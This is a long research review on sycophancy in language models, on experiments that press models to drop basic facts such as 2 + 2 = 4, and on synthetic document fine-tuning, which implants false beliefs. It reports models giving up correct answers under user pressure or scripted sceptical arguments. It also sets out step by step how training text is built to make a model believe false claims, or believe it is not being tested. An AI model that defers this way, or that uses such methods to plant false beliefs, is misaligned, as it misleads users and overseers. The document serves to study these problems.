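A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the lead of the model's original answer. Suppose the lead is 1 and the push is 1.5, so the model switches. After further training, the lead is 6 and the same suggestion has a push of 3. The model now keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion influences it twice as much.

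Similarly, in the real models, training after pretraining made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy. It made suggestions stronger in most of the model families and didn't make them weaker in the others. A larger lead makes a right answer harder to change with a bad suggestion, but it also makes a wrong answer harder to correct.

Models with only pretraining already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each original model and its released descendant, on four sets of questions. The direction was the same in both models in 196 of 200 cases. This ranking of sources is a background assumption the models learned from pretraining text, and later training changed its strength much more than its order.

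Mentioning an option makes these small models more likely to choose it, even when the mention gives no evidence that the option is correct. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. The models' apparent deference to a user may therefore partly be priming.

When a user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models with only pretraining mostly kept the answer, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. If the user instead named a wrong alternative, the further-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of questions, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Some of these models switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain as when they had been unsure. Qwen 2.5, however, gave up only about a quarter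 of the answers it had been most certain of.

Evidence should overturn a loosely held answer more easily than a firm one, so evidence explains this behaviour poorly. Training on human preferences doesn't fully explain it either. In the Tülu 3 family of models, the tendency to give way was strongest after the models had learned to imitate example replies, and the later training on preferences reduced it.

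### Separating sycophancy from rational updating

If a user's opinion is evidence, a model's change of answer isn't enough to show sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025, *BASIL*) measure the extra influence an opinion has because it is the user's. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: when it sees only a piece of evidence, when it is also told that a third party expects the outcome because of that evidence, and when it is told instead that the user does.

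Suppose a model reads part of a negotiation and estimates the chance that it will end in a deal. The evidence is that both sides are willing to compromise. With invented numbers, the answers might be:

| Opinion in the prompt | Probability of a deal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| "Emma believes the conversation will end with a deal" | 0.63 | 0.532 |
| "I believe the conversation will end with a deal" | 0.70 | 0.847 |

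Including someone's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.13, and attributing that opinion to the user raised them by a further 0.32. Only the 0.32 increase measures special deference to the user.

Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with what Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own estimates. If the model estimated a 0.5 chance of a deal before the evidence, and a 0.8 chance of compromise if a deal was coming and 0.4 if it wasn't, its answer should be 0.67. The answer was 0.07 too low without the user's opinion and 0.03 too high with it. Sycophancy happened to make the answer more accurate because it offset the model's underestimate.

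They tested six models on forecasts about conversations and on judgements about morality and cultural norms. When they asked once for a probability, an opinion had a larger effect in all six models if it came from the user rather than a third party. The extra effect on the log-odds ranged from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.07, to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, which multiplies them by 3.2. In GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08. Most of the effect that would have looked like sycophancy in a simpler test of that model was therefore a response to anyone's opinion.

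A user may know more about a case than a stranger with a randomly chosen first name, so some of the extra weight given to the user's opinion could be reasonable. The prompt without opinions also told the model to suppose that the evidence was true, while the other prompts only mentioned it as somebody's reason for their opinion. This makes the third-party effect harder to interpret than the user effect.

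Sycophancy increased error when a model had already moved its estimate too far and reduced error when the model had moved it too little. This is nearly true by definition, because sycophancy pushes the estimate further in the same direction. The overall effect on error was small and differed between models.

Atwell and colleagues tried several remedies. Where the true outcomes were known, they corrected the model's starting probabilities and adjusted its later ones by the same ratio of odds. This reduced the error, while correcting only the starting probabilities increased it. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with two methods, both of which brought its answers closer to Bayes' rule. BayesSFT trained the model on the answers it gave that came closest to the rule, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the closer of two candidate answers.

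BayesSFT and BayesDPO had less clear effects on sycophancy. When the researchers asked for a probability once, BayesSFT reduced the extra effect of a user's opinion, compared with a third party's, from 1.16 to 0.12. But this was largely because the model became more responsive to third parties. Their opinions had barely affected the original model, but now raised the log-odds by 0.66. When the researchers asked five times, the total effect of a user's opinion fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with BayesDPO but rose to 0.77 with BayesSFT.

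Both methods used the same target answers whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so they trained the model to give opinions no weight. The framework, however, assumes that an opinion can be evidence.

### Removing a thousand weights

Similar behaviours can have different causes inside a model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for a shared cause by removing weights that support sycophancy and testing what else changed. They needed access to the weights, so they used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

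For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given up a correct answer because a user suggested another or expressed doubt. If ℓ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic answer, then setting a weight *w* to zero changes ℓ by approximately

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

A large positive value means that removing the weight is expected to make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers averaged this value over the 512 cases. They also estimated how much removing each weight would disturb ordinary factual answers and responses to instructions, and kept the weights whose removal would disturb these most. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights (about one in ten million) to zero. None of the examples they used to choose the weights involved an outside source.

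On new questions, Llama gave way to the user in 38% of cases, down from 57%, and Qwen did so in 29%, down from 51%. The reduction also appeared with new wordings and when the user objected after the model had answered. In the case of objections, Llama's rate fell from 85% to 49%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, an easier version of the academic test, rose from 57.0% to 57.7%, though Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use their context.

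But the models had become less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it endorsed, before and after the removal:

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
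| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the removal weakened the effect of good corrections from reliable sources by 53% and of bad suggestions from users by only 35%. In Qwen, the figures were 25% and 42%, respectively. Llama had also distinguished poorly between users and reliable sources before the removal. A user's bare assertion of the right answer multiplied that answer's odds by about 370, and a reliable source's assertion multiplied them by about 460.

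The researchers then repeated the selection with cases in which models followed reliable sources and there were no user claims. Of the 1,000 weights they found for Llama, 39% had also been selected for sycophancy, compared with 30% for Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 85% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, while weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped by about 1%.

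In these two models, then, deference to users and updating on reliable sources partly depend on the same weights. Many of the weights selected for each behavior weren't shared, so a more precise intervention might be able to change parts of each separately. The shared weights may assess evidence, or they may only make the model more likely to choose any option that the text names, as in the priming that Yao and colleagues found. Testing the altered models on text that merely mentions an option would help to decide between these possibilities.

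The removal had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive validation of users' personal choices, which suggests that these behaviours have different causes. It is unknown whether the largest models share weights in the same way, because the experiments on GPT-5.6 and Claude measured only behaviour, and a larger model could have separate mechanisms that produce similar patterns.

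Ma and colleagues used a different method and also found overlapping components in their four models. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. However, for both pressure and evidence, they compared a model's activity before and after a second message, so some of the overlap may reflect receiving any second message.

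### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also compared models on a mixture of questions. Half were questions the model had first answered correctly, paired with a claim for a wrong answer. The other half were ones it had first answered incorrectly, paired with a claim for the right answer.

| | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
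| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 appears much less sycophantic in the first column alone, but it also rejected most answers from credible sources and distinguished less between a source and a user than Sonnet 5 did. It may have been more confident in its first answers, which would make it less likely to change them no matter who disagreed.

The researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models, so differences in confidence between models can't explain the results. They used system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user and, in the open models, activation steering. The drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in deference to credible sources, at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. Telling Llama to avoid being overly agreeable reduced its rate of giving way from 57% to 22%, but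 also lowered its MMLU score from 57% to 36%.

Making a model update less on all evidence is a poor remedy for sycophancy. Suppose a model multiplies the odds on an answer by 20 when a user endorses it and by 50 when a textbook supports it. Dividing both factors by ten reduces them to 2 and 5, which makes the user's influence far more reasonable. But if the model is 90% sure of a wrong answer, a textbook that supports the right one now only reduces the odds on the wrong answer from 9:1 to 9:5, so the model still favors it. A better remedy would reduce only the user's factor.

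Ma and colleagues trained one version of each model to keep correct answers under pressure, another to accept evidence against wrong answers, and a third to do both. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure made it give way 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted good evidence 54 points less often. On a set of mathematics problems, training the same model only to accept evidence made it 15 points more likely to do so, but also 12 points more likely to yield to pressure.

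Training for both behaviours improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. On questions about obscure people and works, Llama 3.1 yielded 47 points less often and accepted evidence 14 points more often. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable, at least in small models.

Other researchers have tried to train models to resist pressure while still responding to valid corrections. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used separate rewards for several goals, including resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context and getting facts right, and reduced sycophancy in five models. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on conversations with misleading users made models more resistant to pressure without making them less responsive to valid corrections.

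In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each question several times and predict how its other answers would be distributed. They rewarded accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted, so they needed no answer key. The share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Neither figure measures whether the model would still accept a good correction, which also matters in judging a remedy for sycophancy.

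The size of the trade-off may also depend on how researchers measure it. Many of these experiments had the model answer with only a letter, or read its probabilities before it could reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts corrected mistakes as well as abandoned correct answers, and reports that the balance between them depends on how much a model can write before answering. When it can write enough, even an objection with no information can prompt it to find a mistake.

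Training for both behaviours, like the training with BeliefTrack, teaches a model what its designers decided to count as evidence. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the evidence always supported the correct answer, so a model could have scored perfectly by accepting anything that looked like a reference note. Such a model would reject a false answer that a user merely insists on, but accept one that the user supports with an invented encyclopaedia entry. To teach a model to distinguish true notes from false ones, the training would also need convincing false notes and a way to find out that they are false.

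## Experiments that challenge basic facts without evidence against them

A model could easily get most of the questions in sycophancy experiments wrong, so deferring to a confident user is sometimes sensible. It is never sensible when the user insists that 2 + 2 = 5. Sokol and colleagues challenged language models on facts this basic to find out whether the models have anything like Wittgenstein's hinges.

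### The core beliefs study

The researchers argued for five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available by October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

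The models began by rejecting the false claim, often in strong terms. The researchers then followed a path of up to 20 turns, adapting each challenge to the model's last reply and stopping when the model gave way. They used four kinds of challenge:

- Epistemic challenges argue that the model has no real knowledge, only patterns from training text that it can't check.
- Relational challenges make agreement a test of trust or friendship.
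- Concession challenges take something the model has already admitted and demand that it apply the admission consistently.
- Meta-argumentative challenges criticise the way the model argues instead of answering what it says.

None of these challenges is evidence about the shape of the Earth or the capital of Spain. Ma and colleagues distinguish pressure (disagreement without new information) from evidence (new information relevant to the question). The epistemic challenges fall between the two because they give reasons for doubt, but those reasons are about the model rather than the question.

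A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one. Disclaiming certainty while still affirming the truth didn't count as a failure. The researchers ran each case five times in fresh conversations and counted the case as failed if the model failed even once.

By this standard, the researchers were able to make all 16 models fail. The October models usually gave way within three to eight turns, and relational challenges were enough for every one of them. In February, four flagship models resisted social pressure entirely. They replied that trust doesn't override accuracy, even when the researchers threatened to end the conversation. But they gave way when the researchers challenged the status of their knowledge and, in the most resistant cases, then criticized how they argued. The models typically conceded that their confidence only reflected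 their training data, then accepted that this applied to particular facts, and finally withdrew the fact being challenged.

How well a model resists one kind of pressure doesn't reliably predict how well it resists another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged eleven frontier models' moral judgements with a single sentence and measured how much more often each model changed its verdict than it did without that sentence. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

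Sokol and colleagues conclude that the newer models had become better at arguing without gaining firmer commitments. These models held a position until they ran out of rebuttals. They treated basic facts as positions to defend with reasons, whereas people use such facts to reject arguments even when they can't find the flaw. For example, someone who sees an algebraic proof that 1 = 2 concludes that it contains a mistake before finding the division by zero. The models didn't seem to hold any fact this firmly, a pattern that an earlier version of the paper calls "argument all the way down".

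The latest version says the results show that paths to failure exist, not how often models fail. It also withdraws an earlier claim that the order of the challenges makes no difference. A single failure shows that a model won't *always* keep a fact, but the scoring rule makes failures easy to find. If a model abandoned a fact in 10% of independent runs, it would fail on at least one of the five facts 93% of the time.

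### Doubting arithmetic because of how one learned it

The argument that moved the newer models runs roughly like this:

1. The model learned everything, including how to reason, from text it can't check.
2. It therefore can't validate its reasoning without relying on that same reasoning.
3. It shouldn't affirm anything that depends on reasoning it can't validate.
4. It should therefore suspend judgement about whether 2 + 2 = 4.

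A hinge theorist would reject the rule that one should affirm only what one can validate. People can't validate their reasoning without relying on it either. Wright would say that they may trust it anyway unless they have specific evidence against it, and Coliva would say that such trust neither has nor needs a justification. The argument also undermines itself, because the model would need to trust its reasoning to follow the argument. Wittgenstein might have agreed that the model doesn't "know" that 2 + 2 = 4, since he thought "know" was the wrong word for such certainties. A model could concede this and remain just as certain.

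Quine held that people could revise even arithmetic to fit experience. In these conversations, though, arithmetic conflicts with a rule the model has only just accepted, not with any experience. A Quinean would give up the rule, because hardly anything depends on it, while measurement, accounting and most of science depend on arithmetic.

A Bayesian would ask whether anything in the argument is more probable if the fact is false. Suppose the probability that training text overwhelmingly describes the Earth as round is 0.99 if it is round and 0.001 if it is flat. Such text then favours a round Earth by 990 to 1. The researchers pointed out that a model trained on text describing the Earth as flat would call it flat just as firmly. This is true, as it is of anyone who learned geography from an atlas, but it changes neither probability.

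Standard probability theory is even stricter about arithmetic. It gives 2 + 2 = 4 a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower. Some of the challenges required the model to treat all claims as equally uncertain, which is also impossible. For example, the sum can't have a 50% chance each of being 4, 5 and 6.

If an audit showed that someone had corrupted the sums in a model's training text, the model would have a reason to check its arithmetic with a calculator. The researchers, however, gave no such evidence and only asserted that the data were bad.

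### What the failures might mean

Sokol and colleagues count suspended judgement as a failure because the model has stopped affirming something it should treat as non-negotiable. But a model that declines to say whether the Earth is round hasn't adopted the belief that it is flat. These two kinds of failure can differ greatly, and the researchers don't report how many there were of each.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested small models on questions they had answered correctly in two wordings. They pressed each model to accept a wrong answer and saved the conversation at the point where it did. They then asked the question again, telling the model to disregard earlier claims. In 126 such cases, the models gave the right answer 68 times, abstained or hedged 36 times, and repeated the false answer 20 times.

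A model's statements may also be the wrong thing to measure. Pritchard holds that hinge certainty shows in how people act. If a model says it suspends judgement about 2 + 2 = 4 but adds up a restaurant bill correctly in its next message, it is still relying on arithmetic.

The models may only have been going along with the user. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o wrote a lyrical description of a flat Earth, beginning "If the Earth is flat". The first version of the core beliefs paper treated this elaboration as typical of belief, but the latest version says it also fits reasoning from a supposition.

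Models that adopt a wrong answer about equally often can differ greatly in whether they later return to the right one. Dutta and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model adopted the wrong answer in 92.5% of cases and a small Llama model in 95.8%. When they asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model was right every time and the Llama model only 8% of the time. Even the Llama model had not lost the facts. In a separate set of 46 cases, it was right 16 times with the full conversation in its context and 42 times when a neutral exchange replaced the conversation. Sokol and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first failure, so they couldn't observe this difference.

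A model's chain of thought can also reach a different answer from the one the model gives. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models for eight rounds without offering new evidence. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B's chain of thought still reached the right answer about half the time when the model first switched to a wrong one. Accommodation could explain this, but so could a failure to carry the conclusion over into the answer. In one case the user only asked "Are you sure?", and the model's chain of thought concluded C, but the model answered D, which the user had not suggested.

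Evidence from models' internal activity gives some support to the role-play explanation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using a model's internal activity. They then gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and call itself a god. After this conversation, the classifier tended to label false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, but its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

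When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the internal pattern switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour role-play over a change of belief as the explanation. However, their scripts didn't challenge basic facts, so the core beliefs conversations may have worked differently.

A transcript alone can't show whether pressure changed a model's judgement or how the model expressed it. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) simulated two reasoners whose answers moved equally far under pressure. The pressure mostly changed the first reasoner's judgement and the second's way of expressing it. Guo and Cui could tell the two apart only by also measuring each reasoner's judgement before it was expressed.

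### Central and peripheral facts

Of the five facts in the core beliefs study, the capital of Spain is the least central. The models gave up the fact about Spain's capital most easily and arithmetic least easily, as one would expect if they protected central facts. But Sokol and colleagues used only one fact per subject and varied the conversations, so they can't tell what caused the difference. Developers may also have trained models to reject particular conspiracy theories.

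As a control, researchers could pair each central fact with a peripheral one that the model is equally sure of, and challenge both in the same way. If the model maintained both for equally long, centrality would be giving no protection. The model must be equally sure of both because models tend to resist false suggestions better when they are surer of the answer. But high confidence doesn't reliably protect an answer either. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 has abandoned answers in which it stated 98.9% confidence.

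Models can abandon peripheral facts quickly. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the user claimed that most people disagreed. That claim was itself slight evidence, because a planet's nickname depends on what people call it.

The core beliefs study also had no human participants. Its contrast with people rests on earlier work in philosophy and psychology, which describes people defending basic beliefs with excuses and rationalisations. But a person might also admit, after 20 turns of sceptical argument, that they couldn't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and then carry on using it.

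Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, did compare models with people, though with only ten people. Unlike Sokol and colleagues, they also presented contrary evidence. Each of their 1,709 cases includes an observation that conflicts with a general fact, such as a young amphibian living on land when young amphibians live in water. If models keep central facts in the way Quine described, they should explain the conflict in another way, such as by unusual conditions or a mistaken observer.

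The models did three tasks. They chose between two explanations of the observation, one denying the general fact and one citing a special circumstance. They chose which of two statements to revise, the general fact or a statement that there was no special circumstance. They also drew a conclusion in their own words. The table shows how often some of the models protected the general fact:

| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Drawing a conclusion |
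|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 23% | 15% |
| Phi-2 | 91% | 62% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 43% | 38% |

GPT-4 kept the general fact in 80% of cases on one task and 16% on another, although both tasks posed the same conflict. If GPT-4 had a stable ranking of beliefs by centrality, the two figures should have been similar, so the form of the question seems to have mattered more than centrality. In the first task, the rival explanation was an overgeneralisation, such as that young amphibians do not live in water. A model could reject that as a bad explanation without giving the general fact any special status.

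Revising the general fact was often reasonable too. One of the facts was "sharks live in oceans", and a shark in a freshwater lake is a good reason to qualify it. Still, all five people who chose what to revise kept the general facts more often than the GPT models did, and three of them did so more than half the time.

Kim and Thorne also found that models cited special circumstances more readily than they questioned the observation. Someone who reads that an observer found a celestial object closer to the Earth than the Moon might well doubt the observer first. The models seem to have accepted the report, much as the success postulate of AGM theory requires.

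The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an old, small model. It lost general facts about as readily as specific ones when trained on direct denials, but kept the general facts when trained on contrary observations.

### Instability and openness to evidence

When a model abandons a basic fact in response to a sceptical argument, it changes what it says without any change to its weights. This doesn't show that evidence could change its assumptions, because the argument contains no evidence against the fact. A model is open to evidence if its answers change when it gets evidence, change more when the evidence is stronger, and stay the same when there is none. The core beliefs study tested only whether answers stay the same without evidence.

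Models can change many of their answers under pressure while correcting few of their mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when users objected without giving evidence, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned 42% of its right answers but corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 43% and 14%. A model that switched 42% of its answers to one of three other options, all at random, would correct 14% of its mistakes.

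Some larger models check their work when a user objects. Huang and Zhang gave models arithmetic problems about tracking two counters through a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no objection and in 70 to 91% under most of the polite objections. The replies with calculations usually ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without writing any calculations, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make both models appear to give way.

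Sonnet's behaviour also complicates the claim that models have no fixed point. When a user disputed its result, Sonnet used arithmetic to settle the dispute. Arithmetic worked like a hinge in that setting, though nobody challenged arithmetic itself.

Similarly, a model that keeps 2 + 2 = 4 through every challenge might have good judgement, or it might ignore whatever users say. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but was also the least likely to correct its own mistakes. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and corrected itself much more often.

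Researchers have to vary evidence and pressure independently for the same claim to separate these possibilities. Guo and Cui did this with 36 scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall movement, evidence moved Qwen3-8B's verdicts by 0.35 and pressure moved them by 0.12. But when they asked the same model what someone should do, pressure moved its recommendations by 0.18 and evidence had no clear effect.

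Researchers could use the same design to test a model's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In one conversation, they could show the model official notices and independent news reports that the government has moved to Barcelona. In another, they could ask it to accept the move only out of friendship. A model that is open to evidence should take the notices and reports seriously and ignore the appeal to friendship. It is hard to say what comparable evidence against 2 + 2 = 4 would be, so a model's refusal to give up that belief is only weak evidence that it is closed-minded.

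## Experiments that implant beliefs by training

Developers can also make a model accept a claim by training it on text that treats the claim as true, without arguing with the model. Safety researchers would like to use this method to make a model believe that nobody is testing it, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. They would also like to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible mistakes.

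In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers train a model on thousands of machine-written documents that take a false claim for granted. Rowan Wang and colleagues published the method in April 2025. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues refined it in *Believe It or Not* and tested how far the resulting beliefs behave like ordinary knowledge.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

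One of their false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted it in four steps:

1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and thought of particular examples of each kind. It then wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
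3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. As in pretraining, the model learned to predict each next token.

The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the training included some 20 million tokens about a single claim. Describing a whole world also addresses part of a problem that Hase and colleagues raised about model editing, which is that nobody has specified what else should change when one fact is edited. For example, if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the description could specify whether a year would still last 365 days.

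Without the tag and the web pages, the trained models brought up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of how an ALS drug won approval. When they asked it what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned the drug. The tag helps because the model learns to write such documents after the tag but doesn't learn to produce the tag itself.

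This bias is also visible in the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages before and after fine-tuning. It then added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while that model answered other requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on the cake claim began to explain how to bake a cake. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias.

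### Three measures of belief depth

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens may only have learned to repeat them. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. For example, they asked the cake model to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
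- Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim under scrutiny, for example in a debate with another model.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activity when it processes the claim resembles its activity for true statements. They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and direct editing on 24 false claims. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which locates an association in the weights, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and overwrites it. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim, and the researchers set aside ambiguous answers.

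Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. AlphaEdit replaces one short phrase with another, and the researchers found it hard to break a complicated story into replacements of this kind without losing the connections between its parts.

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, though less well with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, both prompted and SDF-trained models used a false theory about financial markets when asked to repair a trading program. Generality alone therefore can't show that a model has given up the true version. The two methods' results differed when the researchers challenged the claims.

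### Warnings, debates and longer reasoning

In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models had in fact been fine-tuned on false information, but the warning lowered their belief in it only slightly, whereas prompted models often returned to the correct answer.

One of the false claims was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. In fact, 59% rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

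The SDF model's answer was partly justified, because the warning didn't identify the false belief. A reasoner who learns that one of its many thousands of beliefs is false should lower its confidence in each only a little. But the warning came with a question about Kansas, which hinted at where the mistake was, so some loss of confidence would have been reasonable. General information about SDF had no effect either, whether the researchers put a description of the method in the prompt or trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of it beforehand.

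In the debates, a second model spent four turns arguing that the implanted claim led to contradictions. SDF models maintained most of their claims and often tried to persuade their opponent, whereas prompted models often conceded.

In the published debate about Kansas, however, the opponent offered little evidence. It kept asking how such a narrow vote could have had immediate legal effects, which is a poor reason to doubt the result because a narrow majority is still a majority. It never told the SDF model that voters had rejected the amendment. Like the core beliefs study, this debate tested whether a model would hold its position against weak arguments, which a model with a well-founded belief should also do.

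In a further test, the researchers did present evidence, pointing out facts about the world that contradicted an implanted claim and asking the model to respond. The SDF models held to their claims, often replying vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. They also told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

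In one case, the model recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, which is good evidence against the claim, but still settled on 450°F. A study by He and colleagues similarly found that models tend to reason towards the view they started with. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so later models might do better.

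### Contradictory evidence from a web search

An appendix to *Believe It or Not* describes the experiment that bears most directly on whether evidence can change a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues set up a fictional agent with a web search tool and asked it an open-ended question about the implanted claim. They wrote the start of the model's response, including a call to the search tool. The tool then returned a detailed, accurate description of the world.

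The SDF models' belief in the false claims fell substantially, and by much more than it had after the warnings or the debates. Text in the context often overrode a belief produced by about 20 million tokens of training, without changing the weights.

The researchers then gave the original model a search result that described the *false* version. Although this model had learned the truth in pretraining, it often accepted the false version. For most kinds of claim, it did so about as often as the SDF models had accepted the true version. Slocum and colleagues conclude that authoritative text in the context strongly affects models whether it is true or false, so the result with the SDF models doesn't show that they recognised the truth.

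Bayes' rule would predict this symmetry if SDF had changed the belief but not the model's trust in search results. Suppose the original model gives the true version odds of 99 to 1, the SDF model gives the false version the same odds, and both treat a search result as 1,000 times more probable if what it reports is true. When a search result contradicts what either model believes, that model ends up with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the result.

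If this interpretation is right, the implanted claim is an ordinary belief that evidence can overturn, and the background assumption is that search results are reliable. The training did not target that assumption, and the experiment presented no evidence against it.

A less favourable interpretation is that the models report whatever the most recent authoritative text contains. The researchers tested this in part by presenting the same description in different ways. It had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it with confidence and authority, and the most as a search result. The models therefore distinguish between sources, as Yao and colleagues also found, but a source that is presented impressively isn't necessarily reliable.

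The description also worked better than arguments, even when it was in the system prompt. It supplied a complete alternative with supporting detail, whereas an argument that a claim leads to contradictions leaves the model to work out what is true instead.

Evidence can succeed more easily in this test than in ordinary use. The researchers ran the search for the model, but a model with high confidence in a false claim may never search for it. The model also answered immediately after reading the page, so it may only have been reporting the page's contents. Because the weights were fixed, any change ended with the conversation.

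Slocum and colleagues conclude that developers who deployed models with implanted beliefs would have to keep those models from seeing detailed evidence of the truth. This would be hard to do for any agent that can search the web.

### Which claims training can implant

The 24 false claims fell into four classes according to how implausible they were to begin with:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
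| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed an uprising in Syria in December 2024 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

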